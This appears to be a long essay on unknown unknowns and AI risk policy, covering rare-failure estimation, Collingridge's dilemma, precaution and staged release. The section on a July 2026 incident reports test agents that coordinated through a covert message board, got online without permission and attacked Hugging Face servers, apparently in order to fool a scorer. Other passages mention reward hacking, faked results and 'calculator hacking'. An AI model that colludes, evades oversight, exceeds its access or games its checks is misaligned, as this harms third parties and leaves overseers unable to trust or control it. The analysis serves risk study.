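In 1930, the damage CFCs would do to the ozone layer was an unknown unknown for everyone. Sydney Chapman published the first theory of how sunlight makes and destroys ozone that year, and it involved only oxygen. Nobody had an instrument that could detect traces of CFCs in the air, so Midgley could not have learned of the danger by asking others. Stirling uses ozone depletion as an example of ignorance.

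By the early 1970s, different researchers had the findings needed to predict that CFCs could destroy ozone. James Lovelock had built a sensitive enough detector to find a CFC in the air throughout a voyage from Britain to the Antarctic, though he wrote in 1973 that the compounds presented "no conceivable hazard". Paul Crutzen had shown that small amounts of nitrogen oxides could destroy ozone through a repeating cycle, and other chemists were studying chlorine from rocket exhaust. In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland connected these findings. Ozone loss then became a known unknown, since chemists could name it but could not say how much would occur or how soon.

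Scientists had already identified ozone depletion as a hazard, but its location, speed and mechanism surprised them. Most models had predicted gradual losses, mainly in the upper stratosphere. In 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by roughly a third. Scientists soon traced the loss to reactions the models had left out, which take place on the surfaces of icy clouds.

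### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had tried to cut them off from the internet, and had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

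The timeline in that report begins two months earlier. On 8 May an agent in training received a task it couldn't complete without the internet, and tried but failed to get online. On 12 May another agent left a note in a shared software store, asking other agents for a missing file. More agents found such notes and added their own, turning the store into an improvised message board. By 26 May some had reached the internet. Around that time an internal team noticed that an agent was using the board and that agents were online without permission.

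Responders traced a 27 June monitoring alert to agents that were using the store as a message board and a route through the network, but on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. The store crashed on 4 July, and responders found that agents had taken control of it. They removed that access, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July. The next day agents were online again and had set up a new message board. The break-in at Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI did not link it to its own agents until 20 July.

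Much of this was a known kind of problem. Researchers had known for a decade about reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score without doing the task as intended. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) had listed collusion between AI agents as a hazard. ExploitGym's creators had warned that some of its tasks might be impossible. OpenAI later found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has documented 44 incidents in which agents defied users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. Some of these may have happened after July.

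The attack was new in form and scale. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the period of the attack for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and that about 700 joined the attack. Some agents ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk because the results would help the others. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. OpenAI has an interest in calling the event unprecedented, but the outside investigators were unpaid and their figures support the claim about scale.

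Someone who had predicted that agents would cheat might still have been wrong about why. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it, since they had already found a way to produce the answers.

The message board is the clearest unknown known. OpenAI says that in early July the board's existence and significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Yet one internal team had seen it in May, and responders had identified it in June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes some signs that the company missed and others it failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

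A joint attack by hundreds of agents on another company looks like an unknown unknown, at least for OpenAI. But someone could have stopped the test in June without foreseeing the attack, by deciding that agents should not be moving through the network, whatever they might do next.

The evidence about who knew what comes mostly from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate the earlier training incidents or check the claims in OpenAI's report. More documents may emerge because Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company, according to Axios.

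### Two objections and a test

One objection to the phrase "unknown unknowns" is that it can justify any policy, because nobody can disprove a danger that nobody can describe. At the June 2002 press conference Rumsfeld said that another way to put his point was that "the absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". This is true only if the search was poor. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a country has hidden weapons, and that inspectors would find them 80% of the time if they existed. If the inspectors find nothing, the chance should fall to

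$\dfrac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 17\%$

If there is a 50% chance that weapons are hidden, and inspectors would find them only 10% of the time, a search that finds nothing lowers that chance only to 47%. For the same reason, a developer that reports finding no dangerous behaviour should also say how likely its tests were to detect any that existed.

Writers on AI policy who accept that some harms can't be known in advance still disagree about how to regulate AI. Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, argues that regulation based on risk management can't prevent such harms. She prefers rules for particular uses, ways of redressing harm, and insurance. Fry also describes some AI harms as unknown unknowns, but complains that the EU's risk categories leave out too many possible harms, and suggests using several regulatory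 instruments together. Accepting that some harms are unknowable can't settle this dispute, which also depends on what regulation costs and who should bear the losses.

The other objection is that organisations can use the phrase to excuse harms they foresaw. OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face attack to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". One of those events was that the test included impossible tasks, which its creators had warned about. The combination may still have been unexpected, but that is a much weaker excuse than saying nobody could have known.

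Both objections call for checking whether anyone described the hazard beforehand, who did, and how specifically. The reporter who questioned Rumsfeld had just named the danger that Iraq might arm terrorists. That made it a known unknown, so a policy against it needed evidence about that danger, which general remarks about human ignorance did not supply. Journalists were writing about sexual deepfakes in 2017, years before the EU legislated against AI-made intimate imagery, so a company that released an image generator in 2025 could hardly call that use unforeseeable. Midgley did have that excuse, because there was no warning for him to find in 1930.

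What people can reasonably do about a warning depends on how specific it is. "AI could be dangerous" fits almost any later event and gives an engineer nothing to act on. "Agents may collude" is a reason to look for messages between agents. "Agents in this test are using this store to move through the network" is a reason to stop the test. In 2008, the US Defense Science Board usefully called the few surprises that a country should be anticipating "known surprises".

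The check can be unfair in hindsight because investigators can usually find somebody who predicted something like the accident, and they rarely count the warnings that came to nothing. An on-call engineer who stopped testing at every alert would complete very few tests. A fairer standard is whether the warning stood out at the time from the others the same people were receiving. A company could also cheat by discouraging its staff from writing warnings down, so a lack of records should count in its favour only if staff felt free to make them.

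## Estimating how much has not yet been seen

Even without knowing what the unidentified hazards are, people can sometimes estimate how many remain, or how often an unseen failure might occur. Doctors, codebreakers and biologists have faced versions of this problem. Their methods use what a search has found to estimate what it has missed.

### The rule of three

Suppose a developer runs $n$ independent tests of a model and sees no failures. If each test fails with probability $p$, the chance of a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that would still give her a clean run 5% of the time is the solution of

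$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \dfrac{3}{n}$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about -3. She can then say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than $3/n$. With 3,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.1%. If people use the model a billion times a day, this still allows a million failures daily. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, she would need three billion clean tests.

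The rule is common in drug safety. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces it in the medical literature to 1975 and warns that it can make a side effect nobody has observed look more common than it is, since $3/n$ is an upper limit and the true rate may be zero. In *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, researchers planned to follow 1,250 patients who took a painkiller. If none had liver trouble, the rate would probably be below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 cases even if the drug was not to blame, so they also needed a comparison group.

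As with the weapons inspections, finding nothing is weaker evidence if the search was likely to miss things. If a developer's automatic grader catches only half of all failures, her bound doubles to $6/n$.

Asking a language model each question only once can miss harmful answers, because the model can answer differently each time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five openly available models. Llama 3.1 8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

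The rule fails if the tests don't resemble real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI tries to make them similar, by taking real ChatGPT conversations, removing the old model's last answer and having the new model write a replacement. The resulting predictions of how often models misbehave were off by a median factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

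Some errors were much larger. In "calculator hacking", a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this 1.7 times per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real environments.

Realistic tests are still limited by sample size. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

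### Good–Turing and the next new type

The rule of three deals with a failure that has not happened. A developer who already has reports of many types of failure may want to know how likely the next report is to be of a new type. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out an estimate while breaking German codes in the Second World War:

$P(\text{next report is of a new type}) \approx \dfrac{f_1}{n}$

Here $n$ is the number of reports and $f_1$ is the number of types that appear exactly once. If an incident database holds 1,000 reports and 50 types appear once each, the estimate is 5%.

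This works because 50 of the 1,000 reports are each the only one of their type. If one report is picked at random, there is a 5% chance that none of the other 999 is of the same type. The next report to arrive is in almost the same position, so its chance of being a new type is also about 5%.

Software testers can use the same formula. In fuzzing, a program called a fuzzer feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to other software to see what breaks. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) compares this to a biologist's survey of insects in a rainforest. Each input is like a captured insect, and its species might be the path it takes through the code. He ran a popular fuzzer on six open-source programs for a total of 8.2 months and found that the estimates were reasonably accurate and improved as testing went on. This was a fairly demanding test because the fuzzer builds on inputs that have already found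 new paths, rather than sampling at random.

*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that the formula is useful even when testers have found no errors. An error would count as a new species, so the chance that the next input exposes an error can't be higher than the chance that it reveals a new species.

The formula estimates the chance that the next report will be of a new type, not how many types remain. A 5% chance could mean 100 unseen types that each account for 0.05% of reports, or 50,000 that each account for 0.0001%. The estimate also depends on how people sort the reports. A fuzzer records paths automatically, but someone has to decide whether a wrong drug dose and a missed drug interaction are two types of failure or one. An analyst who makes finer distinctions will usually have more types that appear in only one report, and so a higher estimate.

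Good–Turing assumes that reports are independent and are drawn from a stable mix of consequences. If a trick for getting past a chatbot's safeguards spreads online, thousands of people may try it and report the same result. Then $n$ rises while $f_1$ stays about the same, so the estimate falls even though nobody has tested anything new.

### Capture–recapture and overlapping lists

Biologists can estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in a second catch. A similar calculation works for lists of hazards. Suppose one panel of experts lists 40 hazards, and another panel lists 30, of which 12 are also on the first panel's list. The first panel has found 12 of the other panel's 30 hazards, or 40%. If it has also found 40% of all hazards, the total is

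$N \approx \dfrac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \dfrac{40 \times 30}{12} = 100$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the lengths of the lists and $m$ is the overlap. Between them the panels have named 58 hazards, so about 42 are missing from both lists.

The calculation assumes that the panels work independently. Panels that read the same papers will tend to list the same hazards, which makes the estimate too low. If they had 20 hazards in common instead of 12, the estimate would drop to 60, and with 50 already named, only 10 would seem to remain. A panel of chemists and a panel of labour economists might list so few of the same hazards that the estimate would be too high.

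The estimate can be too low even if the panels never read the same papers, because some hazards are easier to think of than others. Suppose there are 100 hazards, and each panel has a 70% chance of listing each of 50 obvious ones and a 10% chance of listing each of 50 obscure ones. On average, each panel lists 40 hazards and about 25 appear on both lists, which gives an estimate of 64. Hazards that neither panel could think of have no effect on the calculation. A high estimate from similar panels is therefore good evidence that many hazards are missing, but a low estimate may only mean that the panels think alike.

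Published lists of AI hazards vary widely in what they cover. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a project led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), collects such lists and sorts their contents into 24 subdomains, such as fraud or environmental harm. The March 2026 version has 1,725 entries from 74 documents. Lists covered 8 of the 24 subdomains on average, with a range from 1 to 20. Someone who relied on one typical list would therefore miss two-thirds of the subjects that other authors had raised. Some of these gaps are deliberate, since some authors wrote only about language models.

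Coverage was also uneven. More than 75% of the documents discussed failures and limitations of AI systems, but only 7% covered risks from interactions between AI agents, the kind of hazard behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Two documents picked at random would probably cover the same common subjects and omit the same rare ones, a pattern that makes a capture–recapture estimate too low.

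Even 8 out of 24 probably overstates how much of the field a list covers, because Slattery and colleagues adapted their subdomains to fit the documents they had collected. The figure of 1,725 counts some hazards more than once, because different authors often describe the same hazard in different words.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

A test that records only pass or fail gives no credit for near misses. For example, a model might refuse a dangerous request 9,999 times and comply once. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a request produces the harmful behaviour its elicitation probability. The more requests people make, the higher the worst of these probabilities is likely to be, and the researchers found that it often rises in a regular way. If $Q(n)$ is the probability that one request in $n$ reaches or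 exceeds, then for large $n$

$-\log_{10} Q(n) \approx A n^{-c}$

where $A$ and $c$ are constants. Taking logarithms of both sides turns this curve into a straight line, which the researchers fit to the ten most dangerous requests in the test and then extend.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 requests. One in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million chance ($10^{-6}$) of producing a harmful answer, and the worst has a chance of one in 10,000 ($10^{-4}$). As the number of requests rises from 100 to 1,000, the exponent for the worst request shrinks from −6 to −4, or by a third. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase, it will be about −2.7 for 10,000 requests and −1.8 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 requests would then produce a harmful answer about 1.7% of the time. Yet the developer would almost certainly have seen no harmful answers if she had made each of her 1,000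 test requests only once.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then calculated how likely several versions of Claude were to give a particular harmful answer to each request. They used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among up to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. Forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000 were that close 86% of the time.

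These are good results for such a long extrapolation, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been much further off. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous direction because it gives developers false confidence. The method also did fairly well when the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, correctly predicting in 75% of cases whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

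Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, got worse results with prompts from real users. They took toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and forecast the highest probability, for any one prompt, that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, chosen for its large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050 others, and the forecast was about 60 times too low. Both groups of prompts came from the same pool, so a change in users can't explain the error.

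They say a forecast is accurate only if the line stays straight beyond the test results and the test includes the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures. If the most dangerous kind is too rare to appear in the test, the line describes only the milder kinds. A better formula would not help if the milder prompts carry no information about the dangerous ones.

Schwarzer and Niekum therefore took the unusual approach of fine-tuning the model so that its worst failures would lie closer to the line. On the toxic prompts, this cut the squared error to about a third of its earlier value. They acknowledge that a model might learn to score better without becoming safer.

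Other researchers have found ways to estimate the probability of rare harmful answers from fewer samples. Angell and colleagues create a deliberately unsafe version of a model, collect its harmful answers and weight each one by how much less likely the original model was to give it. They can estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. However, ordinary rewording of a request can change the probability by several orders of magnitude. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests using similar direct estimates in the forecasts that Jones and colleagues make.

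The choice of prompts still matters with these newer methods. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long answers, without access to the models' inner workings. But the researchers generated their prompts mathematically instead of taking them from users, and they warn against reading the results as rates in ordinary use.

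### Changes in use and differences in severity

All these methods estimate what people would find by continuing the same kind of search. A new model may fail in ways its predecessor never did, and new users make requests that nobody made before. Attackers are a particular problem because they deliberately look for inputs the tests missed. Jones and colleagues did not test their forecasts against attackers who adapt to the model or any other change in the kind of request.

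Ordinary changes in use may matter less than expected. When Williams and colleagues separated the sources of error for GPT-5.4, they found that a perfectly realistic simulation would have cut their largest error from a factor of 21 to about 2.5, even though the conversations came from users of an older model. They caution that this is weak evidence about sudden changes in what a model can do. For instance, past chatbot conversations could not have shown how often agents would leave each other notes in a shared software store, because the chatbots had no such store.

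The methods also count failures or types of failure without measuring how bad they are. Good–Turing gives the same 5% whether the next new type of failure is a badly written poem or a blackout. One failure in a billion uses would be an excellent record if the failure were miscounting letters, but perhaps not if it were helping someone make a pathogen. The MIT repository doesn't record severity or likelihood. Carpenter and colleagues try to include severity by combining written scenarios with the methods insurers use to price losses, but this covers only scenarios that someone has thought of.

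## Whether to act before the evidence is in

Governments and developers often have to make decisions about AI before anyone can estimate its dangers well. If they restrict a technology early, they may give up its benefits to prevent a harm that would never have happened, but if they wait for evidence, the harm may come first. The better choice depends largely on whether they would notice a harm in time to stop it.

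### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University in Britain, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He said that people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know about them and can still change the technology. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, sets out his reasoning as a formal argument, roughly as follows:

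1. A technology is either at an early stage of development or at a late one.
2. At an early stage, people can't predict its harmful effects well enough to know what to change.
3. At a late stage, they can see the effects, but change has become expensive and slow.
4. So attempts to control the technology tend to fail at either stage.

Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen how they would affect the air or social life. By the time these effects were obvious, too much else depended on cars to change them easily, a problem Collingridge called entrenchment.

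The second step is weaker than it looks. Croy's list of the car's unforeseen effects includes lead in petrol, which nobody could have predicted in 1908 because nobody had yet thought of adding it. Thomas Midgley discovered in 1921 that a lead compound stopped engines knocking, and leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In 1925 Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government recognised the danger. The United States did not ban leaded petrol for road cars until 1996.

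Officials in 1925 therefore had a specific warning about a known poison, but they lacked independent advice. The leading authority on lead in the 1930s was Robert Kehoe, medical director of the company that sold the additive. His findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure, and Genus and Stirling (2018) use his case in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* to show how a few experts can dominate a field.

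New technologies often create hazards that regulators already understand. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that most of the successes in environmental and safety regulation over four decades involved such hazards. Regulators who understood smoke and toxic waste could control them without understanding every new engine or factory. The article says that control has been harder when the mechanism of harm is new, when the harm depends on how people respond, or when the technology has broad and loosely defined capabilities. General-purpose AI can present all of these difficulties. Some of its harms are familiar, such as fraud committed with a chatbot, but emergent misalignment was a new mechanism that experience with older software would not have revealed.

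The third step also needs qualifying. By the 1980s, refrigerators, air conditioners and foam factories all depended on CFCs, yet governments agreed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol to cut their production and later phased out nearly all of it. Entrenchment did not prevent control, though Collingridge was right that control would be slow. Scientists don't expect ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level until about 2066. Late control works only if the damage done in the meantime is tolerable, and *Social Control of Technological Risks* concedes that its success stories depend on nature being forgiving.

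How entrenched an AI model becomes depends partly on how its developer releases it. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o within days because it ran on computers the company controlled. But when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o altogether in August 2025, so many users objected that it soon brought the model back for paying customers. Bengio and colleagues point out that a developer cannot recall an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

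The early stage can also be very short. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), more than a billion people now use conversational AI every week, less than four years after ChatGPT appeared. The World Wide Web took about 15 years to reach a billion users. In *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, Liebert and Schmidt (2010) criticize Collingridge for never precisely defining "early" and "late". This is a practical problem with AI, because a three-month-old model may already have more users than most countries have people.

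### Keeping decisions correctable

Collingridge thought that since people can't predict the effects of a new technology, they should try to control it by making decisions that are easy to correct. A decision is easy to correct if people can find a mistake quickly and cheaply and fix it at little expense.

Until the evidence is in, decision-makers can keep alternatives available and avoid large commitments that are hard to abandon. According to Genus and Stirling, the projects Collingridge studied included high-rise housing, nuclear power, irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. He found that mistakes were most expensive where projects took a long time to build, came in large units, and needed a lot of capital and specialised infrastructure. Frontier AI has at least some of these features. Bengio and colleagues report that developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment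 in data centres.

Users of AI can follow his advice more easily. A hospital could try an AI note-taker in one clinic and keep staff who can do the work without it. If the notes contained invented symptoms, the hospital could go back to the old system the same week. It couldn't do that if it had already dismissed its typists and rebuilt its records around the software.

Croy objects that correctability costs money, and that nobody can tell early in a technology's development how much to spend on it. In 1908 nobody could have worked out the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars, because nobody knew that monitoring would be needed. The money would also be wasted if the mistakes turned out to be trivial. He therefore recommends including some correctable options among those under development, instead of demanding that every technology be correctable. Liebert and Schmidt note that if people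 took Collingridge's criteria seriously, they might stop developing new technologies altogether.

Collingridge replied that people can judge how flexible a technology is from the technology itself, without knowing what will happen to it. This answers part of the objection well. Nobody needs to foresee a particular harm to know that a company can withdraw a model from its own servers but not one that thousands of people have downloaded. But judging flexibility only shows which option is easier to correct. To decide how much to give up for that flexibility, people also need at least a rough idea of how likely and how serious the mistakes are, and Croy is right that Collingridge had no way to supply one.

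### The evidence dilemma

Writers on AI policy usually call their version of the problem the evidence dilemma. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) used the term to describe policymakers having to weigh the benefits and risks of imminent advances without much scientific evidence. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues say that acting too early may entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

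Collingridge worried mainly about technologies becoming entrenched, but in this version rules can become entrenched too. Suppose a legislature had decided a few years ago to regulate only models that took more than a certain amount of computing power to train. Developers have since made large gains by refining models after their main training and by letting them use more computing power for each answer. As Xavier (2026) notes in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, rules tied only to the scale of training are likely to be incomplete. But companies would by now have organised their compliance around the old threshold, and those whose models fell below it would have a reason to defend it.

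The United Nations panel, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity, puts more emphasis on the danger of waiting. It says that policymakers need evidence to make good decisions but may not get it until it is too late. It nonetheless calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable", and points to harder tests, research on what happens inside models, and monitoring after release. (Yoshua Bengio chaired the International AI Safety Report and is co-chair of the panel, so the similarity between the two accounts is not independent confirmation.)

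At the launch of the panel's report in July 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). This was his own advice, as the panel doesn't recommend policies. But the panel says that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, which suggests that a government could wait a year and learn very little. A government that acts early may not learn much either, because the panel found that the dozens of sets of AI rules and standards already in use rarely measure real-world effectiveness.

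### Precaution and its critics

The precautionary principle comes in weak and strong versions. Under the weak version, people needn't be certain of a danger before they act against it. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, applies this to serious or irreversible environmental damage and covers only cost-effective measures. The strong version puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to introduce a technology. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners issued in 1998, uses this version.

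The best argument for the weak version is that certainty often comes too late to be useful. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most aerosol sprays, four years after Molina and Rowland published their theory and seven years before anyone reported the hole in the ozone layer. Manufacturers had other propellants, so the ban cost fairly little. Regulators could have lifted the ban if the theory had been wrong.

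The strong version rests more on who has the information and who bears the harm. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that an innovation's benefits tend to be immediate and go to identifiable people, while its harms tend to be delayed and spread across society. The developer also knows most about the product. It therefore seems fair to make the developer show that the product is safe, as drug companies must before they can sell a new medicine.

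A drug company tests a particular medicine for a particular condition, but no developer can test a general-purpose model for everything people might ask of it, and even billions of clean tests would not rule out rare failures. Taken literally, a demand for proof of safety would ban general-purpose AI. A regulator could ask for less than proof, but would then have to say which evidence is good enough, and the precautionary principle doesn't help with that.

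Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, made a deeper objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that precautions create risks of their own, so the strong precautionary principle forbids the precaution as well as the technology. For example, a country that gives up nuclear power to avoid accidents may burn more coal. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reports that the Chernobyl disaster killed about 35 people at the time and that scientists project about 4,000 early deaths from cancer, while pollution from coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in the United States in 2010 alone.

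Sunstein thinks the strong principle seems to offer guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They may picture a reactor exploding but not think about the lungs of people who live near a coal plant. The same could happen with AI. The United Nations panel reports that AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. If a regulator had delayed that software until its makers proved it safe, any mistakes the delay prevented would have been easy to count, but few people would have noticed the patients who went blind because nobody screened them.

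This objection does not defeat the weak version, and Sunstein doesn't claim that it does. He also accepts that governments should take special care over potential catastrophes when nobody can assign probabilities to them. He mainly argues that regulators should count the risks of delay alongside the risks of release.

### Permission by default

In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), the American policy analyst Adam Thierer argues that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that serious harm will follow. If governments make policy around hypothetical worst cases, he says, the best cases will never happen. He credits this approach with the growth of the internet in the United States, where companies didn't need official approval to start a search engine or an online shop.

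His strongest argument is that people learn what a technology does mostly by using it, so a ban also stops them from finding out whether they needed the ban. People also fail to foresee benefits as well as harms. An assessment that counts only the ones they have identified will underestimate both, so ignorance alone doesn't favour delay.

Trial and error works well only if people notice the errors and survive them. An online shop that fails costs its investors some money. A pathogen that someone designs with the help of an AI model could spread before anyone traced it to the model. Thierer allows for restrictions where a harm would be immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, but this exception is hard to apply to a danger nobody has identified. His default would have let CFCs through in 1930. (So would any sensible version of the precautionary principle, since nobody had grounds for suspicion.)

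Howell also wants AI development to continue without heavy controls beforehand, but for a different reason. She argues that risk management suited older software because engineers built it to precise specifications. Generative AI keeps adapting and interacts with human institutions that are hard to predict, so a regulator who demands a risk assessment is asking for knowledge that doesn't exist. She accepts that some harm is inevitable while society learns how to use AI, and would prepare to compensate people for it.

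Compensation is a reasonable remedy for a wrongly rejected loan application, but a poor one for a harm that kills many people or bankrupts the company that ought to pay. Insurers also need some idea of how often they will have to pay out, so the lack of knowledge Howell describes is a problem for insurance too. Some tools of risk management, however, do not require foresight. Bengio and colleagues say that several of the measures they list under risk management, including releasing a model in stages, can reduce some unexpected risks.

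Others look for a position between broad restriction and free release. Xavier would have public bodies act on the best evidence available, state what they don't know and revise their controls as they learn. He would also classify each use of AI partly by how easily people could reverse an error. His advice is sensible and close to Collingridge's, though Xavier acknowledges that he has not tested his framework. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan would focus on resilience instead. If-then commitments, under which a developer agrees in advance how to respond to a dangerous capability, also avoid settling everything at the start.

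### What waiting is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that delaying an irreversible decision can be worthwhile, even if it means giving up some benefits, when people will learn something useful in the meantime. This reasoning also applies to decisions about AI.

Suppose a developer can release a model to everyone at once, which would bring benefits worth 100. There is a 10% chance that the model will cause an irreversible harm costing 600. On average, immediate release is worth

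$100 - 0.1 \times 600 = 40$

The developer could instead use a staged release, in which a small group gets the model first and others follow if nothing goes wrong. The delay reduces the benefits from 100 to 90. If the model is harmful, there is an 80% chance that someone will find out during the first stage, before serious damage is done, and the developer will cancel the release. A cancelled release is worth 0. If nobody finds out, the developer releases the model and the harm occurs, for a total of $90 - 600 = -510$. The average value of staging is

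$0.9 \times 90 + 0.1 \times (0.8 \times 0 + 0.2 \times (-510)) = 70.8$

Staging is therefore much better than immediate release. But its advantage comes entirely from catching the harm:

| Chance of catching the harm in time | Value of staged release | Value of immediate release |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30.0 | 40 |
| 20% | 40.2 | 40 |
| 50% | 55.5 | 40 |
| 80% | 70.8 | 40 |
| 100% | 81.0 | 40 |

If the first stage can't reveal the harm, the developer has delayed without learning anything. Staging is worth the delay only if the chance of catching the harm is more than about 20%.

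These figures count everyone's gains and losses together, which a company might not do. If the developer keeps all the benefits and bears none of the harm, immediate release is worth 100 to it and staged release only 82.8, so a purely selfish developer would release the model at once, even though staging is better for society. Some leading developers hold back models that exceed certain risk thresholds, but the United Nations panel notes that they set the thresholds themselves and that nobody outside verifies them.

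OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019. It published a small version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. The delay may still have been worthwhile. In the example, nine out of ten staged releases reveal no problem because there is none, so the benefit from the tenth has to justify the delay in all ten. But staging is limited by what others publish. Two young computer scientists, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy of the full model in August, so in its last stage OpenAI was withholding something people could already get elsewhere.

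Staging also works differently for open-weight models. A developer can offer the model through its own website first and publish the weights later, but if it discovers a harm after publishing them, it cannot undo the release. The United Nations panel rates the ability of such developers to limit misuse as "almost none". It describes the ability of companies that keep their weights private as the greatest of any type of release, but still insufficient.

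The 80% in the example is the chance that a sign of the harm appears during the first stage, someone recognises it, and managers stop the release. If a sign has an 80% chance of appearing, but staff recognise only half of such signs and managers act on only half of those, the overall chance is 20%, and staging is barely worthwhile. OpenAI's staff noticed warning signs before the attack on Hugging Face, but testing continued.

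Some harms are unlikely to show up in a first stage. A small trial can easily miss a rare harm, and slow harms are even harder to catch. No one-year trial of CFC refrigerators, however large, would have revealed damage to the ozone layer. A trial that short might also miss a loss of skill among doctors who rely on AI for a decade.

When nobody has identified the hazard, all these numbers are guesses. If staged release has an 80% chance of catching the harm, it is better than immediate release only when the chance of harm is above about 2.5%. People who put that chance at 1% and at 10% should therefore choose differently, and there may be no data to show whose estimate is closer.

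They might still agree to stage the release, because wrongly releasing at once would lose more than wrongly staging. If the chance of harm is 1%, staging loses about 6 compared with immediate release. If it is 10%, releasing at once loses about 31 compared with staging. A cautious person who doesn't know which figure to believe would find this reasoning persuasive, but it depends on the 80% figure. If the first stage would catch nothing, staging loses 10 whatever the chance of harm.

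## Horizon scanning and scenario planning

A staged release helps only if someone recognises the signs of harm, which is easier if they have some idea what to look for. Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early signs of threats and opportunities that are not yet well recognised. In scenario planning, people describe several different futures in some detail and ask how their plans would work out in each. Both methods can help people identify hazards they would otherwise have missed.

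### Weak signals

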